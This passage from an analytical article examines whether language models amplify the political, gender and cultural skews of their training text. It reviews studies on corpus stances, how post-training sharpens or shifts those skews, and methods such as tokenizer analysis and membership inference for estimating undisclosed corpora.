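| Liberal economic policy | −0.49 | −0.47 | −0.52 | −0.42 |

Ceron and colleagues classify support for the first four policies as left-leaning and support for the last four as right-leaning. All four datasets lean left on all eight policies.

The correlation between training data and model answers averaged 0.88, but the correlation between Pythia's answers and its corpus was not statistically significant. With only eight policies, a correlation must exceed about 0.71 to be significant, and a single correlation of 0.88 has a 95% confidence interval from 0.46 to 0.98.

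This correlation ignores the slope, and it also can't show that a model follows its corpus from one policy to the next. Suppose a model took the left-leaning side of every policy with the same strength, scoring 0.5 on the first four and −0.5 on the last four. Its scores wouldn't reflect that RefinedWeb leans strongly on environmental protection and hardly at all on migration, yet they would have a correlation of 0.91 with RefinedWeb's scores and 0.90 with the Pile's. The reported 0.88 is therefore good evidence that models and corpora lean the same way, but it does little to support any more exact claim.

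The correlation also can't link a model to its own corpus, because the stances in the three corpora are so similar, even though the corpora share no documents. Dolma 3's stances correlate at 0.95 with those of the Pile, on which OLMo 3 was not trained. A model that correlates at 0.88 with Dolma 3 must therefore correlate at 0.69 or more with the Pile.

### Why the strengths can't be compared

The article shows the models' scores only in a bar chart. Even exact values wouldn't settle the matter, because a model's score depends on choices that don't arise in scoring a corpus.

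One of these choices changed between two versions of the article. The latest version takes a plain average over the statements about a policy, while an earlier one, which tested OLMo 2 in place of OLMo 3, gave more weight to statements that the model answered consistently. Suppose a model leans towards environmental protection on four statements, with scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1. The plain average is 0.5. Weighting each score by its own size gives

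(0.9² + 0.9² + 0.1² + 0.1²) / (0.9 + 0.9 + 0.1 + 0.1) = 0.82

RefinedWeb scores 0.59 on this policy. The same answers would count as dampening under one formula and as amplification under the other.

A model's tendency to agree can also skew its score. Four of the six versions of each statement take the same position, and the other two, a negation and an inversion, take the opposite one. If a model agrees with all six and the researchers reverse its answers to the last two, its score for the statement is (4 − 2) / 6 = 0.33 instead of zero. Across a whole policy, this skew cancels out only if equal numbers of statements support and oppose the policy.

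The documents and the statements may cover different topics. In the earlier version, the measured stance on an open foreign policy was negative in the pretraining corpora and positive in the base models. Ceron and colleagues found that most of the statements on this policy concern the European Union, whereas the documents discuss matters such as wars in the Middle East and Ukraine, detention at Guantanamo and US trade. A model could therefore reproduce the views in its corpus on both Guantanamo and the EU and still appear to contradict them.

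In the latest version's counts, RefinedWeb and the Pile support an open foreign policy, which removes the apparent contradiction. The counts probably changed because the new version uses a different model to judge the documents. The choice of judge can therefore determine whether a corpus is classified as for or against a policy, at least when the corpus is fairly evenly divided.

Errors by the judge also tend to make models look more extreme than their corpora. If the judge confuses support with opposition in 10% of the documents that take a side, every corpus score shrinks by a fifth, so a true score of 0.6 becomes 0.48. A model that matched the true scores would then have a slope of 0.6 / 0.48 = 1.25 against the measured ones. GPT-5.4 mini's average precision on the 200 test documents was 78%, so errors on this scale are possible. The base models' inconsistent answers have the opposite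 effect, and nobody has measured which effect is larger.

For a post-trained model, it isn't clear which data should be the baseline. Suppose OLMo 2's final version scored 0.8 on environmental protection. It would amplify the stance of its pretraining data, which scored 0.60, but dampen that of its example answers, which scored 0.94. OLMo 3's example answers likewise had significantly stronger stances than the pretraining corpora on five of the eight policies, and its preference data did on three. However, the scores for post-training data are based on few documents. For example, only 104 of the sampled OLMo 2 example answers took a side on migration.

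### Supreme Court cases

Surveys offer a third point of comparison. *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (Xu, T.Y.S.S et al., 2025) uses 32 US Supreme Court cases on subjects including abortion, the death penalty, gun control and voting rights. For each case, political scientists had already asked between 1,500 and 2,158 Americans a plain-language question with two possible answers.

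The researchers put the same questions to eight post-trained models and collected 30 answers per case at temperature 1. To find the positions in the training text, they searched five open corpora for keywords and the names of the parties, and kept documents of up to about 4,000 words. Llama 3 70B then rated each document from 1 (strongly against the Court's decision) to 5 (strongly in favour), and the researchers converted the average rating for each case into a probability of support.

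The two OLMo models, the only ones trained on exactly the corpus that the researchers searched, had correlations of 0.57 and 0.63 with that corpus, Dolma. Neither correlated significantly with the survey answers. Xu and colleagues also tested whether the differences between correlations could be due to chance. Both OLMo models and GPT-4o, but not Llama 3 70B, were significantly closer to three of the corpora than to the human groups. Llama 3 70B had correlations of 0.53 with RedPajama, a stand-in for its undisclosed corpus, and 0.48 with Democratic respondents, a difference too small to be meaningful. BLOOMZ, a multilingual model, had no significant correlation with any of the corpora used as stand-ins for its training data.

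OpenAI doesn't disclose GPT-4o's training data, but the model's answers resembled Dolma, RedPajama and OSCAR, which also resemble one another. As with the eight policies, a match between any of the models and a corpus doesn't show that the model got its positions from that corpus in particular.

Using Llama 3 70B as the judge could also bias the comparison. If the model's own leanings affect its ratings, the ratings will resemble the opinions of language models whatever the documents contain. This would raise the models' correlations with the corpora but not with people's survey answers, and so favour the main conclusion. On 60 documents that a research assistant also rated, the rank correlation between the two sets of ratings was 0.68, low enough that such a bias is possible.

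Some of the ratings are hard to believe. In *Trump v. Vance*, the Court ruled that state prosecutors could seek the president's tax records. About 86% of Democrats and 28% of Republicans agreed. The documents from Dolma averaged about 1.5 out of 5, which would make them more hostile to the decision than Republican voters. Perhaps the judge rating the documents treated news reports of Trump's resistance as arguments for it, or perhaps the two sides of the question were swapped. If a swap affected the models' answers too, it would distort their comparison with the survey but not with the corpus.

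The corpus may also differ from the public in other ways. In a case on lethal injection, 79% of respondents agreed with the Court that the method was constitutional, while the documents from Dolma averaged 2.25, on the side of opposition. People who write about executions may well oppose them more often than people who answer a survey. A model that reproduced the views in such text would differ from the public without amplifying those views.

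The study has the same problem of scale as the eight policies when used as a test of amplification. Suppose every document about a case mildly supports the decision and is rated 4, which a simple linear conversion turns into 0.75. A model that has learned from these documents might support the decision in all 30 answers, which gives 1.0. The documents and the answers are both unanimous, but the comparison would show an increase of 25 points because the corpus score measures how strongly the documents support the decision, while the model score measures how often the model supports it.

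Xu and colleagues found no significant correlation between the OLMo models' answers and their post-training data. This is a weak result, as they partly acknowledge. Only 15 of the 32 cases had any relevant documents in the example answers, and only 10 had any in the preference data. With 10 cases, a correlation has to exceed about 0.63 to be significant, so they could have missed one as strong as the best result for Dolma.

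### C4, and what extra training shows

*From Data to Model in Bias* (You, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analyzes C4, a web corpus used to train models including T5 and PaLM. A language model labeled C4 texts on 15 topics from the viewpoints of several invented people. The labels showed that the texts leaned strongly progressive on gender equality, LGBTQ rights and abortion rights, but were fairly balanced on economic topics.

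The finding on social topics agrees with the scores for RefinedWeb and the Pile, but the finding on economics doesn't, since both corpora score below −0.4 on liberal economic policy and on restrictive financial policy. C4 may differ from them, but the two teams also chose different topics and labelled the documents differently. Until someone applies one method to all these corpora, the strength of their economic skew remains uncertain, and so does any claim that a model exaggerates it.

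You and colleagues also compared the corpus with models' answers and tested the effect of further training. They conclude that political bias in web text can pass into model output. Feng, Park and colleagues had tested this influence in 2023, in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, by continuing to train existing models on partisan text. In an earlier version of their paper, Ceron and colleagues wrote that this and similar experiments can change a model's leaning slightly.

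Experiments that train an existing model further on skewed text are better evidence of cause than any correlation, as the pronoun swap in the Pythia models was for gender. They don't measure amplification, because the model has already learned from a much larger amount of other text. If a model's stance score is 0.2 and further training on text with a score of 0.9 raises it to 0.3, the model has moved towards the new text but is still far less extreme. A test of amplification would need a model trained from the start on text with a known skew.

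### Cultural preferences

The Supreme Court cases on abortion and the death penalty are the closest these studies come to comparing a corpus's moral positions with a model's. Work on culture has mostly examined more concrete matters, such as which dishes, names and places a model prefers or recognises. Tarek Naous and Wei Xu collected 58,086 such items from Arab and Western culture, in both Arabic and English, for *On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models* (2025).

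One test used sentences that only an Arab name, place or other item fits, such as a sentence about cooking an Arab lunch, and measured how often a model gave a Western item a higher probability than an Arab one. The ideal result is 0%. In English, the models preferred the Western item in about 15 to 30% of comparisons for names and places, and the figure was usually higher in Arabic. The test compares the models with the correct answer rather than with the corpus, so it shows a Western skew but not its source.

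To look for the source, Naous and Xu gave models a text and asked them to pick out the item it mentioned. In Arabic, Llama 3.3 70B found 95.6% of the Western places but only 80.7% of the Arab ones. In English it found nearly all of both. One explanation could be that Arab places are rare in the training text. The models' corpora are not public, so Naous and Xu counted the items in mC4, a large multilingual web corpus, as a proxy.

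Rarity explained only part of the problem. Models did badly on some items that appear fewer than ten times and best on those that appear between about 1,000 and 100,000 times, but accuracy fell again for items that appear more than a million times, especially in Arabic. Many of these frequent items are ordinary words with a second meaning. The Arabic name of the popular dish "makloube", for instance, also means "flipped", whereas "lasagna" has only one meaning in either language.

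Double meanings also make word counts an unreliable baseline. Suppose the Arabic word for makloube appears a million times in a corpus, 20,000 of them as the dish, and the word for lasagna appears 60,000 times, always as the dish. A simple word count would put the Arab dish at 94% of mentions, when its true share is 20,000 out of 80,000, or 25%. A model that chose makloube a quarter of the time would match its corpus, but compared with the word count, it would wrongly appear to favor the Western dish far more than its corpus does.

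## What post-training does to an inherited skew

Most people use assistants rather than base models, and an assistant's skew doesn't necessarily come from its pretraining text. OLMo 7B Instruct associated most occupations with women, although its pretraining corpus, Dolma, leans male. The example answers used in OLMo 3's post-training lean left more strongly than its pretraining text.

Post-training can sharpen an inherited skew, keeping the base model's lean but reducing variety, so a 60:40 split might become 85:15. It can also reverse the skew, moving the majority to the other side. It can add a new skew when the example answers, or the people who rate answers, favour something the base model didn't.

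### Two kinds of tuning

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model on example answers with the same next-token prediction loss as pretraining. The argument that a model reproduces the skew of its training text therefore applies again, with the example answers in place of the corpus. If 70% of those answers support a policy, a model that learned them perfectly would support it 70% of the time.

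Preference tuning doesn't aim to match any proportions. In a common method called PPO, developers use raters' choices between pairs of answers to train a reward model, which gives each answer a score. They then adjust the language model so that its answers score highly. DPO works directly from the raters' choices, without a separate reward model. Both methods penalise the model for moving away from a reference model, usually the one that SFT produced. The quantity to maximise is

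average reward − β × KL divergence of the tuned model from the reference model

where β sets the strength of the penalty. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one answer to another can't improve the total. That is only true if

reward − β × ln(tuned probability / reference probability)

has the same value for every answer. Rearranging gives

tuned probability = reference probability × exp(reward / β) / Z

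where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, give the same relation in the form that DPO uses. For two possible answers, Z cancels out:

new odds = old odds × exp(reward difference / β)

Suppose the reference model makes 60% of its cooks women, and answers about one gender earn 0.1 more reward. The table gives the resulting split between women and men:

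| β | Higher reward for women | Higher reward for men |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 62:38 | 58:42 |
| 0.2 | 71:29 | 48:52 |
| 0.1 | 80:20 | 36:64 |
| 0.05 | 92:8 | 17:83 |

In the standard model of raters' choices, a reward difference of 0.1 means raters pick the higher-scoring answer only 52.5% of the time. Yet at β = 0.1, which Bhatia and colleagues used for DPO, that slight preference turns a 60:40 split into 80:20. At 0.05, their setting for PPO, it gives 92:8. With no reward difference, the split stays at 60:40 for any β. The formula gives the end point that training moves towards, but real training usually stops before reaching it.

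### Raters who prefer the familiar

A reward for depicting women, regardless of occupation, adds the same amount to the log-odds of a woman in every occupation, so it would shift mechanics as well as cooks towards women. A reward sharpens skews in both directions only if it favours whichever gender is already more likely in each occupation.

In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue that raters favour typical text because people like what is familiar. They call this typicality bias and tested for it in pairs of answers that people had rated. Reports of the size of the effect differ. The Decoder's *Verbalized Sampling is a simple prompt technique* reports that, across 6,874 pairs, raters "almost always" picked the answer that base models ranked as likelier. Analytics Vidhya reports that raters chose typical answers 17 to 19% more often when both answers were equally correct.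 If that means 1.17 to 1.19 times as often as the less typical answer, raters chose the typical answer in only about 54% of pairs.

A small bias can still matter, as the cooks showed. Typicality bias adds a term to the reward:

reward = quality + α × ln(reference probability)

where α is the strength of the bias. Putting this into the earlier formula raises each reference probability to the power 1 + α/β. If two answers are equally good, the effect is the same as sampling at a temperature of 1 / (1 + α/β). With α equal to β, an occupation with 60% women goes to 69% and one with 30% women goes to 16%. By contrast, a reward of 0.1 for women at β = 0.1 takes the same two occupations to 80% and 54%.

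With both effects present, the log-odds follow a straight line:

tuned log-odds = quality difference / β + (1 + α/β) × reference log-odds

A slope above 1 means sharpening, and the offset is a lean that the rewards added. "Quality" covers anything else that raters reward, including agreement with their politics. The formula applies to single answers rather than groups of answers, so a majority spread over many answers can still shrink, as the women's names did at low temperatures.

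Collecting more ratings wouldn't remove the bias toward conventional answers. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) points out that raters really do prefer such answers, so even a perfectly estimated reward would preserve the bias.

### What to compare

To tell these effects apart, researchers need the base and tuned versions of one model, the same prompts for both, and a measurement of the tuning data. With invented shares of women among cooks:

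| Base model | Example answers | Tuned model | Likely explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 60% | 85% | sharpening |
| 60% | 85% | 85% | skew copied from the examples |
| 50% | 85% | 85% | new skew from the examples |
| 60% | 30% | 30% | reversal copied from the examples |

The top two rows differ only in the middle column. Preference data needs a different measurement because what matters is how the chosen answers differ from the rejected ones.

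Using the same prompts for base and post-trained models is difficult because base models often don't answer questions. Bhatia and colleagues made a small change for the base models, adding the word "Response:" to each question.

### How much tuning narrows the output

Lovering and colleagues gave eight base models and their tuned versions three tests, including the marble test. The second used word problems, such as naming the species of a tree struck by lightning in a grove with known numbers of each species. The third asked for a whole number drawn at random from a stated interval. They measured variety as entropy, which is 1 bit for an even choice between two options and 0 for certainty. On average, the tuned models had 0.50 bits less entropy than the base models for marbles, 0.36 less for word problems and 1.19 less for random numbers. The tuned models had 47, 42 and 55% of the correct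 entropy, respectively, which implies that the base models' average was within about 15% of it.

The comparison between base and tuned models isn't perfectly fair, because Lovering and colleagues told only the tuned models to match the numbers in the prompt, and the base models gave much of their probability to words other than the options. But on the random-number test, the base models put 82 to 96% of their probability on valid numbers, and entropy fell most on that test.

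Lower entropy does not always mean a stronger preference for the majority option. The GPT models and the largest Gemma model tended to choose the more numerous colour, which exaggerates the majority. Others often chose by position, so they picked the rarer colour whenever it appeared in the position they favoured. On marbles and word problems, always assigning a 70% probability to the more numerous option would have beaten every tuned model.

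In *Evaluating language models as risk scores*, Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024) gave language models ten facts, such as age and place of birth, about each of 160,000 people from US Census data and asked whether the person earned more than $50,000. These facts don't settle the answer, so a good model should often be unsure. The base models' probabilities clustered around 50%, while the tuned models' were often near 0 or 100%.

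Llama 3 70B shows the change most clearly. The base version's confidence was on average 7 points lower than its accuracy, and the tuned version's was 22 points higher. Both versions ranked people equally well, giving a random high earner a higher score than a random low earner 86% of the time, so tuning mainly made the answers more extreme.

The base models' caution may partly come from the format. Cruz and colleagues asked each question with the options in both orders and averaged the results, so a model that always favoured option A would give everyone a probability of exactly 50%. When they asked for a numerical probability instead, most tuned models became better calibrated, with GPT-4o mini's calibration error falling from 0.24 to 0.05.

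### Where the narrowing happens

A newer comparison follows one model through each stage. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked models to choose among options with stated probabilities, such as 70:30, and repeated each request 200 times. Their error measure is the share of answers that would have to change to match the target. Averaged over five targets, the error for OLMo 2 was:

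| Stage | Error |
| --- | --- |
| Base model | 0.236 |
| After SFT | 0.321 |
| After DPO | 0.411 |
| After a final stage of reinforcement learning | 0.442 |

Extra training alone doesn't seem to cause this. A version of Qwen2.5 trained further on trillions of tokens, without instructions, had an error of 0.168, slightly lower than the base model's 0.203. The instruction-tuned version's error was 0.540.

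Jang and colleagues also varied how much of the change that tuning makes to a model's parameters they applied, while keeping the prompt the same. The error grew as they applied more of the change, and it grew further when they went 25% beyond the released version. This is better evidence than a comparison of two finished models, because only the amount of the change differs.

Tuning did not sharpen every split. Llama 3.1 8B's error on the 70:30 target fell from 0.15 to 0.02 after tuning, although its average error over the five targets rose. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* likewise reports that some models are more varied than their target.

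Researchers disagree about which post-training stage is responsible. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Liu in which supervised fine-tuning (SFT) preserved variety and direct preference optimization (DPO) reduced it. In OLMo 2, both stages increased the error. Mistral 7B's output became less varied, although its developers describe only SFT. The answer probably depends on the data and the model family.

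The prompt states all these targets, whereas a skew inherited from a corpus is not stated as a number. *Echo Chamber* (2025) comes closer to testing an inherited skew. It trained models of 150 million and 1 billion parameters on known mixtures of mathematical text, then applied reinforcement learning. The tuned models produced more of one kind of text from the mixture and almost none of the others. Reinforcement learning thus sharpened the pretraining mixture, but rewards for correct mathematics may not act like rewards for opinions.

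### Training variety back in

The narrowing isn't inevitable. In *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026) trained 12 released models, most of them already post-trained, to draw random numbers from 24 kinds of probability distribution. They used two methods. One trained the model on the correct probability of each next token. The other was ordinary SFT, except that each prompt appeared many times, with a newly drawn answer each time.

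Both methods worked about equally well, reducing the typical error by a factor of two to four on 12 kinds of distribution that the models hadn't trained on. The success of the second method suggests that SFT itself doesn't destroy variety. Example answers usually show only one reply per prompt, so training on them does little to teach a model a spread of replies.

Some of the benefit carried over to ordinary language. When asked 100 times for things such as a random city or food, Qwen3-14B gave different answers 11% of the time before the training and 49% after the version of the training that used correct probabilities. Eight of the 12 models gave more varied answers, but the smallest Qwen model and both Llama models became more repetitive. Many models also got worse at arithmetic word problems. Baldelli and colleagues didn't test gender or politics, and a wider range of answers wouldn't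 necessarily match the corpus's proportions.

### When stances change

Bhatia and colleagues tracked the stances of Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters through post-training. They asked the models 550 questions on 11 topics, including abortion and immigration, and used GPT-4o to classify each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed. They also measured the stances in the tuning data in nearly the same way, which few other studies do.

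In one experiment, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) moved the smallest Llama model's answers on immigration towards the most common stance in the example answers it was trained on. In WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot, 72.3% of the relevant examples were neutral. After SFT on WildChat, the model's share of neutral answers rose by 38 percentage points, and most of that change came in the first tenth of training. In Alpaca, whose answers an earlier OpenAI model wrote, 67% of the relevant examples were supportive. After SFT on Alpaca, the same base model's share of supportive answers rose by 15 points.

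In a sample of 500 neutral examples from WildChat, 62% avoided the question and 38% discussed both sides. A model trained on such examples can look balanced because it avoids questions, even if the answers it does give lean as far as before.

Tuning data can also introduce a skew with no obvious political content. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* describes how Hamilton and Mimno traced a stock story pattern, involving the name Elias and a lighthouse, to 3,053 stories in one open model's post-training data. Someone who compared that model only with its pretraining corpus would probably attribute the pattern to amplification.

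Bhatia and colleagues conclude that ordinary preference tuning barely changes the stances set by SFT, because the chosen and rejected answers in common datasets usually take similar positions. But on climate change, their figures show that support rose by 20 points after PPO and 27 after SimPO, a related method. Both increases are larger than the 15 points they count as a clear effect of SFT on Alpaca.

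The researchers then built 9,453 pairs of answers, one supporting a position and one opposing it. DPO strongly reinforced the model's support for immigration when the supportive answers were preferred, but moved it only partway toward opposition when the opposing answers were preferred. The odds formula can produce this pattern. If tuning multiplies the odds of a stance by 9, a stance at 50% rises to 90%, while one at 10% rises only to 50%.

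PPO changed little even with these pairs, which Bhatia and colleagues attribute to its penalty for moving away from the reference model. But DPO also has such a penalty, and they trained DPO with steps 20 times larger, so the difference may not come from the methods. In PPO, a lower β allowed more change, as the formula predicts. In DPO, they report that a lower β led to less change, perhaps because their runs stopped well short of the maximum.

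### Political lean in reward models

Preference tuning can shift a model's politics without any political instructions if the reward model scores one side's statements higher. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 write 13,855 pairs of statements, each with one left-leaning and one right-leaning statement on the same topic. Three open reward models, all trained on ordinary human preferences, gave higher average scores to the left-leaning statements.

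Fulay and colleagues then trained reward models to prefer true statements to false ones, using four sets of facts and three sizes of Pythia. They removed the little political content they found in the data, but 11 of the 12 models still scored left-leaning statements higher on average than right-leaning ones. The lean was strong on climate, energy and labour unions, and it reversed on taxation. A simple model based on three-word sequences didn't show the same pattern on most of the datasets, so wording alone probably doesn't explain the lean.

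The reward models' preference for left-leaning statements may come from pretraining, since a reward model starts as a base model and Pythia's corpus leans left. If so, preference tuning could apply the corpus's lean again to a base model that already has it. GPT-3.5 may also have written the left-leaning statements more convincingly. Fulay and colleagues didn't measure how much training on these rewards would shift an assistant's politics.

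A 2023 study by Santurkar and colleagues found that base models leaned right and that tuning reversed this by moving them left. The base models' rightward lean seems at odds with the left-leaning corpora that Ceron and colleagues measured, but Santurkar and colleagues used a different baseline, survey respondents.

### When the pretraining text is responsible

An assistant may lean the same way as comparable passages in its pretraining text, but more strongly. Researchers can say it exaggerates what it learned from that text only if the extra lean didn't come from the tuning data or rewards.

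Typicality bias would pass this test. Raters who merely like familiar answers have no view about cooks, so the direction of the skew would still come from the model's earlier training. The best sign of typicality bias would be a slope above 1 across many occupations or policies, with skews growing in both directions. The female majorities of OLMo 7B Instruct fail the test because they run opposite to the skew in Dolma.

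Political leans are harder to attribute. If the finished OLMo 3 leaned further left than its pretraining text, it might have amplified that text's lean, or it might have copied the example answers used to tune it, which lean further left than the text. Tuning the same base model again on politically balanced examples and preferences would help distinguish these explanations. Outside researchers can't run that experiment on an assistant whose developer releases neither the base model nor the tuning data.

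## Estimating the skew of training text that is not disclosed

Developers of the most widely used assistants keep their pretraining text secret, so researchers cannot compare the skew of a model's output with the skew of its corpus. For example, a model whose political articles are 72% left-leaning amplifies the skew if its corpus is 64% left-leaning, but dampens it if the corpus is 80% left-leaning.

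Security researchers call the task of estimating such a share distribution inference. *SoK* (2023), a survey of what language models memorise, describes it as a game in which a player receives a trained model and guesses a property of its training data, such as the proportion of documents written by people of one gender. The player is scored on improvement over random guessing, but an estimate can beat chance and still be too imprecise to measure amplification. OLMo 7B's base model differed from its corpus by 8.5 points on gender, so an estimate of the corpus that was wrong by 10 points could have hidden or reversed the effect.

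### Public corpora as stand-ins

When a model's training corpus is secret, most researchers use a public corpus as a proxy, as Xu and colleagues did with RedPajama for Llama 3 and Naous and Xu did with mC4. This method requires only a way to label the public documents, and it directly measures the share of each opinion in the proxy. Its main weakness is the assumption that the secret corpus has similar shares.

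Public corpora differ in their political skew. In Ceron and colleagues' counts, left-leaning documents made up between 62 and 72% of the political documents in four pretraining datasets. Even if an undisclosed corpus falls within that range, a researcher who uses one of the four as a proxy could be wrong by as much as 10 percentage points.

It may not fall in that range, because developers change web text before they train on it. They filter out pages that they consider poor, add text under licence from publishers, and repeat sources that they value. The table follows 100 political documents from a public web crawl through these steps, with invented numbers:

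| Step | Left | Right | Left share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public web crawl | 64 | 36 | 64% |
| A filter keeps 60% of the left-leaning documents and 50% of the right-leaning ones | 38.4 | 18 | 68% |
| The developer adds a licensed archive of 8 left-leaning and 12 right-leaning articles | 46.4 | 30 | 61% |
| The archive appears three times instead of once | 62.4 | 54 | 54% |

A researcher who knows the crawl but not the later steps would use 64% as the baseline. If 60% of the model's output were left-leaning, the model would seem to reduce the skew, when it actually amplifies it by 6 points.

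Some researchers count the documents from news sites with known political leanings, as Ceron and colleagues did to check their classifier. This method avoids judging individual documents, but it assumes that each article shares its outlet's leaning. It also ignores documents from unrated sites, such as forums, blogs and company pages, which could lean quite differently. The outlets on Ceron and colleagues' list supplied only about 1.3% of the documents in Dolma 3.

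### Working back from a tokenizer

Companies that keep their training text secret often publish their tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, because customers need it to estimate the cost of a query. *Data Mixture Inference* (Hayase, Liu and colleagues, 2024) shows how to calculate from a tokenizer what kinds of text its developers built it on.

Most tokenizers are built with a procedure called byte-pair encoding. It starts with single bytes, which for English are single characters, and finds the most frequent pair of neighbours in a large sample of text. It merges that pair into one token, then repeats the count and merge until it has as many tokens as the developers want. The published tokenizer lists the merges in order, and that order depends on the mixture of text in the sample.

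A small example shows how. Imagine a sample that contains only English and computer code, with these invented frequencies per 1,000 pairs:

| Pair | In English | In code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "t" and "h" | 30 | 10 |
| semicolon and line break | 2 | 50 |
| "i" and "n" | 20 | 20 |

If English makes up a share e of the sample, the frequencies in the mixture are 10 + 20e for "th", 50 − 48e for the semicolon pair and 20 for "in". If the tokenizer merged the pairs in the order of the table, "th" was more frequent than the semicolon pair, which was more frequent than "in". The first inequality, 10 + 20e > 50 − 48e, means that e is more than about 58.8%. The second, 50 − 48e > 20, means that e is less than 62.5%. The order of three merges therefore narrows the English share to a range of less than 4 percentage points.

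Hayase and colleagues use thousands of merges and recount all the pairs after each one, because every merge changes the later counts. They estimate the frequencies from their own samples of each kind of text, and small errors in these estimates usually make it impossible to satisfy every inequality at once. They therefore look for the mixture that breaks the inequalities by the smallest total amount.

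They tested the method on tokenizers they had trained on known mixtures. For mixtures of ten languages, the typical error was about 0.015 percentage points. It rose to about 1.3 points for mixtures of five kinds of English text (web pages, books, Wikipedia, academic articles and code), which are much harder to separate because they share most of their vocabulary. Random guessing would be off by about 20 points.

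Applied to commercial tokenizers, the method estimated 39% non-English text for GPT-4o, compared with about 3% for GPT-3.5, and 63% code for GPT-3.5. These figures describe the text used to train the tokenizer, which may differ from the text used to train the model. Meta reported that about 82% of the first LLaMA model's training text came from two web collections and 4.5% from books. From the model's tokenizer, the method estimated 11% web text and 23% books, and Hayase and colleagues suspect that Meta trained the tokenizer on a different mixture. Developers also reuse tokenizers. OLMo uses the GPT-NeoX tokenizer, which was trained on the Pile, so applying the method to it would estimate the contents of the Pile rather than those of Dolma, OLMo's training corpus.

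The method could in principle use left-leaning and right-leaning text as its categories, but it relies on differences in how often pairs occur, and these would be tiny for two articles in the same language on the same subject. Suppose "th" has a frequency of 30.0 in left-leaning text and 30.2 in right-leaning text, and "in" has 30.1 in both. If the tokenizer merged "th" first, less than half of the text leans left. If the true frequency of "in" is 30.15, the same order means that less than a quarter does, so an error of under 0.2% in one count moves the upper limit on the left-leaning share by 25 percentage points.

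Errors of that size are unavoidable, because nobody has a sample of exactly the articles a company used. When Hayase and colleagues used Wikipedia to estimate the frequencies for tokenizers trained on web text, the typical error for ten languages grew about a hundredfold, to 1.7 points. That would still be accurate enough for languages, but a similar mismatch could be larger than the difference between two political sides. Tokenizers also usually don't merge across spaces, so the list doesn't include phrases such as "death tax". It may roughly show how common "she" is overall, but not how often "she" appears near "engineer".

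### Testing whether a text was in the corpus

Another approach is to use membership inference tests, which estimate whether a model's training data included a given text, usually from the probabilities the model assigns to it. A model should assign slightly higher probabilities to an article it was trained on than to a similar article it was not trained on. If these tests worked well, researchers could run them on large sets of left-leaning and right-leaning articles and count how many of each were in the corpus.

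Membership inference tests, which try to tell whether a model trained on a given text, don't work well on single documents. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, tried existing tests on models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters that had trained on the Pile, a corpus anyone can check. In most settings, the tests barely beat random guessing. This is partly because developers train on a huge corpus for very few passes, so one document has little effect on the model, and partly because text outside the corpus can overlap with text in it. For example, a news report that was not in the corpus may share long passages with several that were.

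The most demanding way to test whether a document was in a model's training text is to train many reference models, some with the document and some without, and measure how much difference it makes. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) applied this test to models of up to 1 billion parameters, using text from C4. The test had some success, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen included document gets a higher score than a randomly chosen excluded one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

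Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Up Membership Inference*, argue that the tests do work if researchers combine many documents. A simple calculation shows how weak evidence adds up. If included paragraphs score a tenth of a standard deviation higher on average than excluded ones, the AUC is 0.53 for a single paragraph and 0.99 for the average over 1,000 paragraphs, provided that their errors are independent.

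Testing a whole collection can show that a particular newspaper's archive was probably in the corpus. But a skew also depends on how much of each side's text the corpus contains, and a small difference in writing style can badly distort estimates of those amounts. Suppose a test flags 60% of the articles that were in the corpus and 50% of those that were not. If it flags 55% of left-leaning articles and 53% of right-leaning ones, the corpus appears to include half of the left-leaning articles and 30% of the right-leaning ones. But if left-leaning articles are slightly more formulaic, the test may flag them 2 points more often whether or not they were in the corpus. In that case, the corpus included only 30% of them, the same share as on the right, and the apparent skew came entirely from style. Duan and colleagues found that existing tests are highly sensitive even to small changes in a text,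 so an error of 2 points is plausible.

### Sampling from the model itself

If a base model reproduces its corpus, the easiest way to learn about the corpus is to sample text from the model. Researchers can generate a few thousand documents from an empty prompt and label them. They need access to the base model, because an assistant's documents would also reflect its post-training.

Estimating a corpus's skew from the model's output is circular when the aim is to measure amplification. The estimate assumes that the model reproduces the skew of its corpus, so the difference between the output and the estimate is always zero. Without that assumption, the same output is compatible with different corpora. If 72% of the political documents a model generates lean left, the corpus share is 72% if the model reproduces its corpus, 65% if it multiplies the corpus log-odds by 1.5, and 78% if it multiplies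 them by 0.75.

Measuring amplification in a model with a public corpus doesn't reveal how much a model with an undisclosed corpus amplifies a skew. A researcher could measure how strongly OLMo amplifies the skew, assume that the other model does the same, and use that figure to estimate the skew of the undisclosed corpus. But any amplification calculated from that estimate would be OLMo's, because the researcher assumed it at the start.

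Free samples are still useful for other questions, such as which languages, subjects and types of document a corpus contains. They can also contain long word-for-word passages from identifiable sources, which is good evidence that those sources were in the corpus. But a model memorises text more easily when it appears many times in training, so the number of such passages doesn't show what share of the corpus came from each source.

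### Working back from the weights

Many companies release a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, but not the training data. In *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025) try to recover suitable training text from the weights. Their method needs the weights from before and after a round of training, and a large public collection of text to search. It uses gradients, which describe how training on a document would change the weights, to select the public documents that best match the actual change.

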